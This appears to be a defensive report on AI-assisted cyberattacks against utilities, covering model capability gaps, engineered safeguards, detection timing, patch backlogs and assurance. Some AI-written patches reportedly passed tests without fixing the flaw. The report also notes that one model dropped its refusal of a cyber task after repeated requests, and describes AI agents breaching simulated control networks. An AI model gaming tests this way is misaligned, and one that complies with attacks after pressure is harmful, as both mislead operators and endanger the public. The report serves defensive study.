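AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that delay in July 2026 by comparing two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it on short tasks, and as one released nearly seven months before it on simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

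In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, at the upper end of AISI's range. Closed models may have pulled further ahead between the two estimates, since AISI matched open-weight models only with closed models from before the jump in April, or the two groups' methods may differ. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

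If freely available models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, one as capable as Mythos Preview would have become available between August and November 2026. One as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in mid-November, would follow between March and June 2027. Cost would not hold attackers back. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also made the least progress.

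Developers can try to lengthen the lag before rivals catch up. One way rivals catch up is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole told Congress that distillation copies the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, so restricted release may delay copying as well as misuse. Nobody appears to have measured how long this delay is, and a rival can also catch up through its own research.

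### What a few months are worth to a utility

A head start of four to seven months looks almost useless to a utility. Plant equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, so a utility that replaced its controllers at a steady rate would replace between 2% and 6% of them during those months. It could not redesign its network in that time either, and might not finish choosing a contractor.

But operators can fix the most exposed weaknesses without new equipment. Staff can often disconnect a controller from the internet or change a factory password within days, and they don't need an AI model to tell them to. Attackers used these weaknesses to get into American water systems in July. Fixing them would not stop a capable attacker who came through the office network, but that attacker would have to do far more work and would be more likely to be noticed.

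The events of 2026 show that a head start does little for operators who do not use it. The official warning in April gave American water utilities about three months to prepare, yet attackers still found more than 100 systems to target in July. Some utilities must have acted on the warning and so were not among the victims, but another four months would probably have changed little for the others.

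These operators lacked someone with the time and knowledge to do the work. A developer that delays a dangerous model by six months will protect them more if it also pays for a technician to visit. The technician should check how the utility's own engineers connect from home, because disconnecting a controller can cut them off too, and they may quietly reconnect it the first time a pump fails at night.

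## Engineering that keeps a plant safe after a break-in

A utility is unlikely to find every way into its network, and AI models are getting better at finding the ones it missed. Some engineers therefore assume that an attacker will get in, and decide which outcomes the plant must still prevent. If a tank has a separate switch that cuts the pump's power when the water rises too high, an attacker who takes over the pump's controller still cannot make the tank overflow.

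The US Department of Energy developed this approach and calls it cyber-informed engineering. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, ordinary security measures defend the digital layer, while engineered controls act directly on the physical process or on the algorithms that run it. The approach mostly concerns two of the five conditions for a direct injury: the harmful change and the failure of the protections.

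### Working backwards from the worst outcome

The department's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has a stricter version for the most important sites, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. The project began in 2016, after years of work on flaws in energy systems had convinced INL's researchers that nobody could patch them all (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*).

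*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), which describes the method, tells the team to assume that the attacker already has every password and physical access to the site, understands the process, and can pay for the necessary equipment and engineers. In 2020 a small waterworks could reasonably have thought that such a capable attacker would not bother with it. The assumption is more realistic now that AI can supply some of the expertise cheaply, though AI cannot provide physical access to the site.

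The team, which should include engineers and security specialists, first names the outcomes the organisation could not accept. It sets a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair, and lists events that would exceed it, including ones known from accidents and natural disasters. It then drops any event that nobody could cause through a computer. Each remaining event gets a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six measures: area affected, duration, number of systems hit, confidence in the repaired system, safety, and cost. The team multiplies each score by a weight from 1 to 3, adds the results, and divides the total by the highest possible total.

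INL's worked example is an accident at a new power plant. The plant lost power, which shut down the control system, and neither backup oil pump started. The steam turbine slowed to a stop without lubrication, which cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. An attacker who caused the same failure could do the same damage. The event scores 38 out of 70, or 54%.

Deaths add little to an event's score under the weights in that example. An event that killed several workers but scored zero on everything else would get 10 out of 70, or 14%, and giving safety the maximum weight would raise this only to 20%. The safety score also leaves out harm that results from long outages, although the duration score partly makes up for that. Organisations can choose their own weights, but one that wants to prevent deaths should probably keep every potentially lethal event on its list, whatever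 its total score.

Next, the team traces what each outcome depends on, working backwards from the equipment that would have to operate wrongly to the controllers, networks, documents, suppliers and staff connected with it. It looks especially for "unverified trust", such as a supplier's remote connection that nobody checks. The resulting file is a fairly complete guide to sabotaging the plant, so Freeman and colleagues want strict limits on who can see it. Frenos had to give its AI models information about their targets before they could plan attacks, and an intruder who found this file could give it to an AI model for the same purpose.

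The team then plans the attack, working out what an attacker would need to know, which equipment they would have to control, and where the possible routes meet. There may be only a few of these choke points. Oberhaus describes an INL study of how an attacker could cut a large gas company's supply to power plants. INL narrowed its focus from thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better security.

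Finally, the team removes or limits the digital path. INL calls a change a "protection" if it makes it impossible to cause the outcome by cyber means, and a "mitigation" if it only makes the attack harder, easier to detect or cheaper to recover from. INL's example of a protection is the switch in the tank, which has a float that rises with the water and, at a certain height, physically disconnects the pump from its power supply.

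A protection covers only the outcome that the team identified. The float switch stops the tank from overflowing, but an attacker could still leave the pump off until the tank ran dry. If the fire brigade depends on that tank, running dry may be more dangerous than overflowing.

INL has carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with large American utilities and defence sites. Oberhaus calls the first trial, at Florida Power and Light, a success, but was writing for INL. Nobody seems to have compared attacks on plants that used the method with attacks on plants that did not. Staff can still check a particular protection without such a study, for example by lifting the float by hand to see whether the pump stops.

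### Dividing the network

Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Commonly, a firewall separates the office network from the plant network and lets only a few listed machines exchange data across it. Someone who steals an office password should then be unable to use it to reach a controller. SANS says attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in undivided networks, while the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-structured ones. SANS sells training in this subject and gives no figures for the difference, but the claim is plausible.

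Segmentation usually fails because somebody has left a route open. In a 2026 SANS survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, 31% of the incidents they described involved compromised logins shared by office and plant systems, and 24% involved an exploited firewall or other device at the network's edge (Hinton, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, 2026). In SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of all incidents. Engineers and suppliers need some of these connections for their work, so a utility cannot close them all.

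AI probably weakens segmentation more than it weakens the other protections, because segmentation depends on software, passwords and settings, which a model can probe for hours at little cost. AI models took over a separately administered part of the network on AISI's Zero Energy range. But no defenders were watching, and a boundary that slows an intruder is much more useful when someone is there to notice the intrusion.

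### Letting data out but not in

A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the plant side to a light detector on the office side. Managers can still see how much water the plant is producing, but an attacker who has broken into the office network cannot send a command back through the gateway, however capable their AI model, because the office side has no light source.

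An attacker has to find a way round the gateway instead. Plants need software updates, new schedules and help from suppliers, which may arrive on a memory stick, on a technician's laptop or through a second connection that someone installed for convenience. The gateway doesn't check that the readings it passes on are true. It also rules out remote control, so it suits a power station with staff on every shift better than a pump 30 miles from the nearest operator.

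### How often a safety system fails by chance

Gateways and segmentation keep attackers away from the controls. A safety instrumented system protects people if the controls do something dangerous anyway.

Engineers can calculate how well a safety system protects against accidents by using the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system will not work when the process needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* calls this the preferred measure for systems in "low-demand mode", which means less than one demand a year, according to their *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. For these systems, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, which assessors use to certify equipment.

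| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Worst case within the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

Some faults trigger an alarm and staff repair them at once. Hidden faults matter more. A valve that has seized open looks normal until someone tries to close it, so staff have to find such faults by testing. Suppose that hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the system every T hours. By the end of the interval, the chance that the system has failed is about λ × T. A fault is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. This gives

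average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fault occurs about once in 57 years. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours, and the formula gives 0.0088, or about one failure in 114 demands, which is within level 2. If the process needs the safety system once in ten years, the dangerous event happens about 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088 times a year, or roughly once in 1,100 years. Testing every six months would halve that frequency.

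Adding a second, identical safety system helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The average chance that both are out of order is then about (λ × T)² / 3, or 0.0001. In practice, the same faulty part or careless technician may affect both. If 5% of faults affect both systems, the chance is about 0.0005, and shared faults account for more than four-fifths of it.

### What an attacker does to the calculation

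In lecture slides on these calculations, Lundteigen (2007) assumes that dangerous failures "come as random events". But an attacker can deliberately push the process past its limit and disable the safety system at the same time. The intruders at the Saudi plant may have been preparing to do this.

The calculation for accidents multiplies 0.1 by 0.0088 because a demand and a hidden fault are independent. When one person causes both, the chance that the safety system will fail rises from 1 in 114 to near certainty. If attackers managed this at a plant once in 100 years, the safety system would still have its level 2 certificate, but attacks alone would cause the dangerous event at a frequency of 0.01 per year, about 11 times the frequency from accidents.

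Nobody knows how often such an attack would succeed, and the failure history of valves and sensors can't be used to estimate it. Frequent testing also helps less, because a tampered system could pass every test and fail only when the attacker wants it to. A duplicate of the same make adds little protection, since an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Freeman and colleagues warn that an attacker may recognise the backups in a power plant and manipulate several systems at once. In the example with two safety systems, that would raise the share of faults that affect both from 5% towards 100%.

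The safety integrity level remains a good guide to how well a safety system protects against accidents and against attacks that reach only the ordinary controls. A plant can put the safety system on a separate network to keep attackers away from it. Many safety controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to their program, but this works only if staff turn the key back after maintenance.

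### Relief valves, floats and small pumps

A spring holds a typical relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel is high enough to push it open and let some of the contents escape. The valve has no computer or network connection, so nobody can switch it off remotely, but it can still stick. The table adds a relief valve to the example's safety system and assumes, for illustration, that the valve has a 1% chance of failing.

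| Chance of failure when the process passes its limit | Accident | Attack that disables the safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system | 0.0088 | 1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.000088 | 0.01 |

In an accident, the valve backs up a system that nearly always works, but in the attack it is the only protection left, and it prevents 99 explosions in 100.

The valve's 1% figure depends on maintenance. Valves corrode, deposits block them, and workers sometimes isolate one for repair and forget to reopen the line. Designers also size a valve for particular accidents, and an attacker might cause at once several faults that they had considered only separately. The released material may be toxic or flammable, so a valve that saves workers from an explosion can endanger people nearby unless it discharges somewhere safe.

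Relief valves also don't protect against hazards other than pressure, such as too much lye in drinking water. An engineer can limit that danger by choosing a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount, or by feeding the pump from a tank that holds only a day's supply of lye.

How a simple device is wired can determine whether it keeps working during an attack. To protect water mains, a presentation from the American Public Works Association (APWA) suggests fitting a pressure switch after each pump and wiring it to the pump's controller. If the switch only sends a signal to a programmable controller, an attacker who has rewritten the controller's logic could make it ignore the signal. INL's float switch avoids this problem because it cuts the power itself.

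### Running a plant by hand

Most of these devices make a process safe by stopping something, which can leave customers without water or heat. To keep the service going, staff have to run the equipment by hand, as crews did in Minnesota in July 2026. Wright (2026), who manages INL's work on cyber-informed engineering, testified that manual operation had saved lives in the water sector, but she gave no examples.

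Some processes are too fast to run by hand, and Freeman and colleagues note that a power grid depends on many of them. Manual operation also needs gauges that work without the control system, and a local switch that overrides the controller. Old waterworks often have both. Wright warned that the ability to run critical functions by hand must not be "digitized away" during modernisation.

A utility can measure this ability by working out which functions its staff could keep going and for how long. Suppose a town has 12 pump sites, and each needs a one-hour visit, including driving, every eight hours. That is 36 hours of work a day, or 252 a week. Four operators on 12-hour shifts can supply 48 hours a day, so they would get through a weekend. On ordinary 40-hour weeks, they could supply only 160 of the 252 hours.

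*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of practitioners in SANS's 2026 survey thought their staff could run all critical processes safely by hand for over 48 hours if central control was lost. A further 34% thought they could manage this in part, and 40% had no idea either way. That leaves at most 11% who said they were not capable, so not knowing seems to be a bigger problem than known inability, and it is much cheaper to fix.

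These are self-assessments, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Such a plan may cover only a few hours, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the ability has collapsed.

Senior executives were far more confident than practitioners. When SANS asked them what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their office IT, every one who answered expected production to continue, and 62% expected it to run for a time on manual controls. SANS asked practitioners a different question, and Hinton notes that it did not say how many executives replied. Still, only 58% of the executives' incident drills require attendance by the plant managers and front-line operators who would have to work the controls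 by hand. Experience is also scarce, and 68% of respondents to the main survey said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

The US government now wants operators to last much longer than 48 hours. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes CI Fortify, an initiative CISA announced in May 2026 to prepare operators for a conflict in which attackers target OT networks while communications are failing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants plans for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". Isolation means cutting the plant's network off from the outside while its automation keeps running, which takes far fewer people than manual operation. CISA also advises practising the switch to manual operation in case isolation fails.

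A utility can start with a discussion exercise that Wright recommends, called "Day without Automation", in which staff work out whether they could operate if their digital systems were unavailable or unreliable. It takes little more than an afternoon, and would at least give some of the 40% an idea of whether they could. Finding physical faults, such as a hand valve that has rusted shut, would take a real trial.

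### Costs, remote access and small staffs

Physical protections can pay for themselves by preventing accidents. The turbine failure in INL's example cost $42 million. If a plant expected such a loss once in 100 years, preventing it would be worth about $420,000 a year, before counting any injuries. A float switch and its wiring cost far less than that. Stopping a working plant to install the device often costs more than the device itself, and staff then have to test it regularly. Freeman and colleagues add that any design change can introduce new risks.

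The best time to add protections is therefore when a utility is rebuilding anyway. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) helped the state's environmental agency build cyber-informed engineering into its grants and loans for water projects. Wright reports that 66% of the projects funded for 2026 committed to using it, and 85% for 2027. These commitments don't mean the protections have been installed, but the grants and loans reach towns that would never hire a security consultant. Andrew Ohrt, who co-wrote the American Water Works Association's guide to the approach, told INL that 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward, and that smaller utilities will find them easier.

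Utilities had good reasons for giving up some of the older protections. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* explains that many utilities have small staffs, and that remote connections let one employee watch a distant pump, receive alarms at night, or have a supplier diagnose a fault without a visit. Wright also credits automation with lower costs and more reliable service. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before covering holidays and illness, and a town with one part-time water operator cannot do that.

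John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, made a similar objection in November 2026 to an industry coalition's recommendations for protecting OT. He told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that the advice was all good but 15 or 20 years late. He said some old systems cannot be replaced easily or even isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

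This objection is convincing against one-way gateways and strict segmentation, which remove connections that people use. It is much weaker against relief valves, float switches and undersized dosing pumps. A utility can install these and keep its remote access, because they limit what anyone, including its own staff, can do through the connection. A utility that cannot isolate an old controller therefore has even more reason to install them.

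Manual operation is harder to justify on cost, because it needs staff that utilities don't have. Neighbouring utilities could share crews, which would work well for a single broken pump but badly in a wave of attacks like the one in July, when the neighbours would have needed their own crews.

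## Detecting, patching and recovering against faster attackers

A crew can take over a pump by hand only after somebody notices that it has stopped. Once an intruder is inside a network, the defenders are in a race, and they prevent harm if

time to detect + time to respond < time the attacker needs

Detection ends when somebody recognises the intrusion, and the response ends when the attacker can get no further. The attacker's time runs from the first break-in until someone gets hurt or loses a service they depend on. AI shortens this time, as in the laboratory test where models reached a control network in just over 16 minutes.

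### A slow intruder and a fast one

Plants rarely publish how quickly they catch intruders, but *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) simulated 1,000 attacks on a small factory. With fixed defences, the factory took an average of 196 minutes to detect an attack and 310 minutes to contain it, both counted from the attacker's first action. With software that adjusted the defences as evidence came in, the averages fell to 51 and 90 minutes.

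Suppose that a human team needs five days to get in and cause harm, and that a team using AI needs four hours. On average, the fixed defences would contain the human team's attack long before it caused harm, but would contain the AI-assisted attack 70 minutes too late. In practice, containment times vary. If the defenders have the same chance each minute of containing an attack that is still under way, their chance of containing it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average containment time.

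| Time the attacker needs (assumed) | Chance of containment, average 310 minutes | Chance of containment, average 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Four hours | 54% | 93% |
| One hour | 18% | 49% |

These chances are probably too high, because Ghanem's averages leave out attacks that the defenders never contained.

The time an attacker needs also includes however long the physical process takes to become dangerous. A water tower with two days' supply adds 2,880 minutes, so a 16-minute break-in makes little difference if someone checks the tower every day. A pressure vessel may add only seconds, too few for any security team to respond in time.

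### Which measures buy time

SANS recommends five controls for industrial networks, which Rob Lee and Tim Conway chose after analysing past attacks on control systems.

| Control | What it involves | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | A plan written around operations, with exercises | Shortens the response |
| Defensible architecture | Segmentation, an equipment inventory, log collection | Lengthens the attack |
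| Network monitoring | Continuous watching with tools that understand industrial traffic | Shortens detection |
| Secure remote access | A list of every outside connection, and limits on each | Lengthens the attack or closes a route |
| Vulnerability management | Fixing the flaws that matter most to operations | Closes some routes |

Incident plans for offices often begin with shutting systems down. Dark Reading's *5 Critical Components of Effective ICS/OT Security* describes an industrial plan that also prepares staff to keep operating during an attack, since the attacker may want the plant to stop.

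In their August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA gave more specific advice, and told owners of other makes to follow whatever applied to their equipment. Only one of their measures, taking controllers off the internet, removes the target for these attackers, who found controllers using services that scan the internet. An attacker who comes in through the office network could still reach a controller that is off the internet. The agencies put an inventory first because owners who leave their equipment to contractors may not realise it is exposed.

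Stronger logins and disabling unused functions slow attackers down by giving them more obstacles to get past. Patching closes the routes that depend on known flaws. Logging helps detect an attack only if somebody reads the logs in time. If staff reviewed the logs once a week and always spotted any intrusion recorded in them, they would catch the five-day attacker before the harm in about 71% of cases and the four-hour attacker in about 2%.

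The attackers disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, so a search for known malicious software might miss them. The agencies suggested that staff look instead for unusual behaviour, such as a change to a controller that has no matching work order. A small waterworks that writes work orders can do this check on paper.

### Why a patch can take months to install

Testing a patch and waiting for a shutdown to install it can take a plant many months. Ghanem describes controllers that restart only once a year, during a planned outage. If a patch for such a controller needs two months of testing and could come out at any time of year, the average wait is eight months (two for testing and six for the next outage), which is longer than the lag between leading AI models and open-weight ones.

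Releasing a patch can increase the risk until it is installed, because an attacker can compare the old software with the new and work out what the flaw was. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to do this. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says an attacker can now afford to study a system found at only one target, because the work may take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM".

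Safety checks account for part of the delay. A patch may change more than the flaw it is meant to fix, and a valve closing half a second later could matter a great deal, so engineers have to confirm that alarms and automatic shutdowns still work as they did.

AI could write patches faster, but that would not remove the need for these checks. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the software's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw, and some subtly changed how the program worked. Newer models may do better, but an operator would still want to retest a pump controller after any change to its software.

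Some machines will never receive another patch. Ricardo Villadiego, who runs the security company Lumu, writes in *How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats* that many utilities still use Windows 95, NT or XP. Microsoft stopped supporting all three long ago.

### More flaws found than fixed

AI has made finding flaws much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

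The public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVE, has grown accordingly. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German report. Another count found 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, and VulnCheck found that this share had stayed steady. At a steady share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. Google's researchers use a much narrower count, which is also rising, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

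Anthropic's public ledger shows where the work piles up. It covers flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
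| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of these reports directly, without outside review, so some are probably false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher about the same ledger. It counts only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares the 217 with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

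KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the total of 217 counts flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave the broader total as 421 in early September, so it had since risen by 208, while the narrower total had risen by 15. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain some of its tone. But even 208 patches in two months is very few compared with 12,000 new findings.

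Maintainers also have to spend time on invalid reports. Poireault writes that the maintainer of curl, the data-transfer program, had assessed 34 recent reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products, so it cannot measure the whole gap. Its published entries do include some software that matters to plants, such as open62541, a free library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. A fix to the library has to reach the manufacturers that built it into their products, and then each plant has to test and install it. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

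A waterworks cannot keep up with 100,000 flaws a year, but most of them are in software it does not use. Dragos' *Five Critical Controls* advises ranking the rest by their effect on operations rather than their severity score. A moderate flaw in an internet-connected pump controller can be far more urgent than a critical one in a machine that only prints reports.

### Protecting equipment without a patch

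Operators who cannot patch a machine can block the routes to it. They can place a firewall in front of an old controller that lets only one or two listed machines through. They can also switch off functions nobody uses, or lock the controller's program with its key switch if it has one. These compensating measures make the flaw harder to exploit but do not remove it.

Such a measure protects only the route it covers. If a technician connects an infected laptop behind the firewall, the old flaw is as dangerous as ever. Physical protections such as float switches do not depend on the route an attacker takes.

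For many controllers, a compensating measure works better than a patch. If a controller was built to accept commands from any sender, fixing a programming error will not change that, and the main protection is to keep unauthorised users off its network.

Rare equipment has been hard to protect because no company could make money from protecting it. Wieczorek told Alspach that a system might have only 12 units worldwide, and that AI agents now make it affordable to build protection for them. This is plausible, but he sells security services and gave no example of a plant that had used agents this way.

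### AI in the defenders' hands

The AI Security Institute tried using AI models to search its own cloud computing platform for weaknesses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a copy of the platform that held no real data. In one approach, models read the source code. In another, an AI agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach things a researcher should not see. A human specialist also directed a model and approved each action.

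The exercise uncovered a serious configuration error that let one user reach other users' data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using under £150 of computing, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

Reading the code seemed to need the fewest resources but took the most human time. It produced the most alarming reports, and experienced engineers had to work out which were exaggerated or already dealt with. AISI could fix what it found because it employs such engineers, but few small utilities do.

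AISI also found that a basic commercial alerting system on the platform flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. A utility with an alerting system may therefore still be unable to detect an AI intruder, and it can only find out by testing the system.

Most utilities could not copy this exercise directly, because letting an AI agent probe a working plant is risky and few waterworks have a replica to practise on. A safer option would be to have a model read the utility's network diagrams and firewall rules.

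### Adjusting defences during an attack

Ghanem's proposal uses AI to decide how closely to watch and what to restrict as an attack develops. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for making a series of decisions without knowing the true situation. The software estimates how likely it is that an intruder is present and updates that estimate with each new piece of evidence.

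Several signs that are each too weak to justify waking someone to investigate can justify it together. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that someone has stolen an engineer's password. A login at 3 a.m. is ten times as likely if the password is stolen, which raises the chance to about 9%. Programming software then starts on a machine with no maintenance planned. That is also ten times as likely if the password is stolen, so the chance rises to about 50%.

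The software can then propose an action, such as recording remote sessions or asking for a second login check. A separate, much simpler program checks the proposal against fixed safety rules. If the action breaks a rule, the system does nothing or only watches more closely. Operators must approve any action that could affect production.

In the simulation, 24.7% of attacks reached the physical process under fixed defences, compared with 3.3% under Ghanem's system. But closer monitoring of just the remote-access gateway and the engineering workstation cut the figure to 13.1%, achieving more than half of that reduction. A utility could do that now, without AI. Ghanem designed both the system and the test, and assumed that the sensors and logs were reliable. The result justifies trying the system on a cyber range, but not relying on it in a plant.

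### Why an automatic response can be dangerous

Security software in an office can immediately disconnect a laptop it suspects has been compromised. If the alarm was false, one person loses an hour's work.

In a plant, disconnecting a machine can cause the condition an attacker wants. If security software cuts off a SCADA server, the operators lose their view of the process. If it isolates a water tower's sensor, the pump may keep running on the last reading it received. A command it blocks might come from an attacker, or from an operator trying to stop the process in an emergency. Even inspecting messages more carefully can delay them, and some control loops depend on exact timing.

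False alarms make this worse. In the simulated factory, Ghanem's system produced 11 a day and fixed defences produced 9. Software that isolated a machine after every alarm would disrupt the factory several times a day with no attacker present. An attacker who knew what triggered the alarms could also set them off deliberately to make the software stop the plant.

Villadiego wants AI to cut harmful connections before an attack reaches the control systems. His company sells network security, but his argument for speed is reasonable, since a person who takes 20 minutes to answer the phone cannot stop a 16-minute intrusion. The best place for an automatic cut is the link between the office and the plant. If the staff have tested that the plant can run safely on its own, they would lose some production data and remote access for a few hours after a false alarm there. Inside the plant, a person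 who understands the process should decide whether to cut a connection.

Governments also advise keeping people in charge. On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology (Beard, 2025, *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*). The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that they have a good reason to use it in a plant, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight. The principles cover all uses of AI in operational technology, not only security. CISA later advised against giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. A defensive agent that could reprogram every controller would be a valuable target for attackers.

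### Responding to AI hacking tools

By November 2026, CISA had dealt with numerous intrusions, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of the work. Its guide of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), finds that attackers using these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. Most of its advice is therefore familiar, such as to expose fewer systems to the internet, divide networks, and patch the riskiest flaws first. If a machine can't feasibly be patched soon, CISA suggests removing it or using compensating measures.

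The advice on detection is more specific to AI. CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that stop working, and keeping logs on a separate system where an intruder cannot alter them. An AI agent that tries hundreds of things in a few minutes is easy to notice. An attacker can tell it to slow down, but defenders then have more time to respond.

CISA also wants organisations to name people who may carry out containment measures that managers have approved and staff have tested beforehand. This could save more time than better software. In Ghanem's simulation with fixed defences, about 114 minutes passed between average detection and average containment. If an hour of that was spent finding a manager willing to disconnect the plant from the office, advance approval would cut the total time to containment from 310 minutes to 250. That would still be ten minutes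 too slow to stop the four-hour attacker, so the operator would also have to detect the intrusion sooner.

### Clean copies, spare parts and practice

When an attack cuts off a service, fast recovery can prevent deaths, because the danger from cold homes or diverted ambulances grows the longer the outage lasts. Fast recovery cannot undo the harm from an attack that causes an explosion.

To recover a controller, staff need a known clean copy of its program, often called a gold copy. The August advisory recommends checking the software on controllers against such a copy. A gold copy matters most when an attacker has changed the control logic, as happened at several sites of one organisation in July 2026, because resetting passwords does not undo the change.

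The backup copy has to be out of the attacker's reach, and someone has to update it after every legitimate change. Otherwise operators may restore the settings for a pump that the town has since replaced. Operators should also keep older versions, in case the intruder was already inside the system when they made the latest one. Ghanem recommends checking the backups before taking strong action against an intruder, who may start destroying things once the defenders' response becomes obvious.

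In the earlier example of manual operation, a town's four operators could keep its 12 pump sites running by hand over a weekend. If restoring a controller from a clean copy takes two hours, including the drive, two technicians can restore all 12 in 12 hours. Without clean copies, they would have to rebuild the programs from old drawings, which could easily take longer than the operators could keep the pumps running.

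Some attacks also ruin the hardware, as at the Polish wind and solar farms. Two spare controllers may be enough for ordinary breakdowns, because these rarely happen at several sites at once, but an attack that wrecks all 12 controllers would leave ten sites waiting for deliveries. If neighbouring towns use the same model, they will order it in the same week, and the maker may have stopped producing it years ago. A town that cannot afford 12 spares can at least decide which sites to restore first, starting with the one that supplies the hospital.

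Discussion exercises help settle who calls whom, but staff should also restore a real controller from its backup during a planned outage. They may find that the backup is three years old, or that the only laptop able to load it no longer starts.

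## How each sector checks that its defences work

A utility doesn't know that a controller's backup works until someone restores the controller from it. Assurance is evidence, checked by someone with reason to be critical, that a system is as safe or secure as claimed. The four main ways to produce it are an audit against rules, an assessment of outcomes, a test by simulated attackers, and a structured safety argument backed by evidence.

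### Four ways to check a defence

In an audit, a regulator or a hired auditor compares what an operator does with a written list of rules. A pass shows that the operator followed the rules during the period examined, often the past one to three years. Two auditors should reach the same result, which makes audits easy to enforce. But an operator can obey every rule and still be easy to attack, because the rules were written with particular attackers in mind and can take years to amend.

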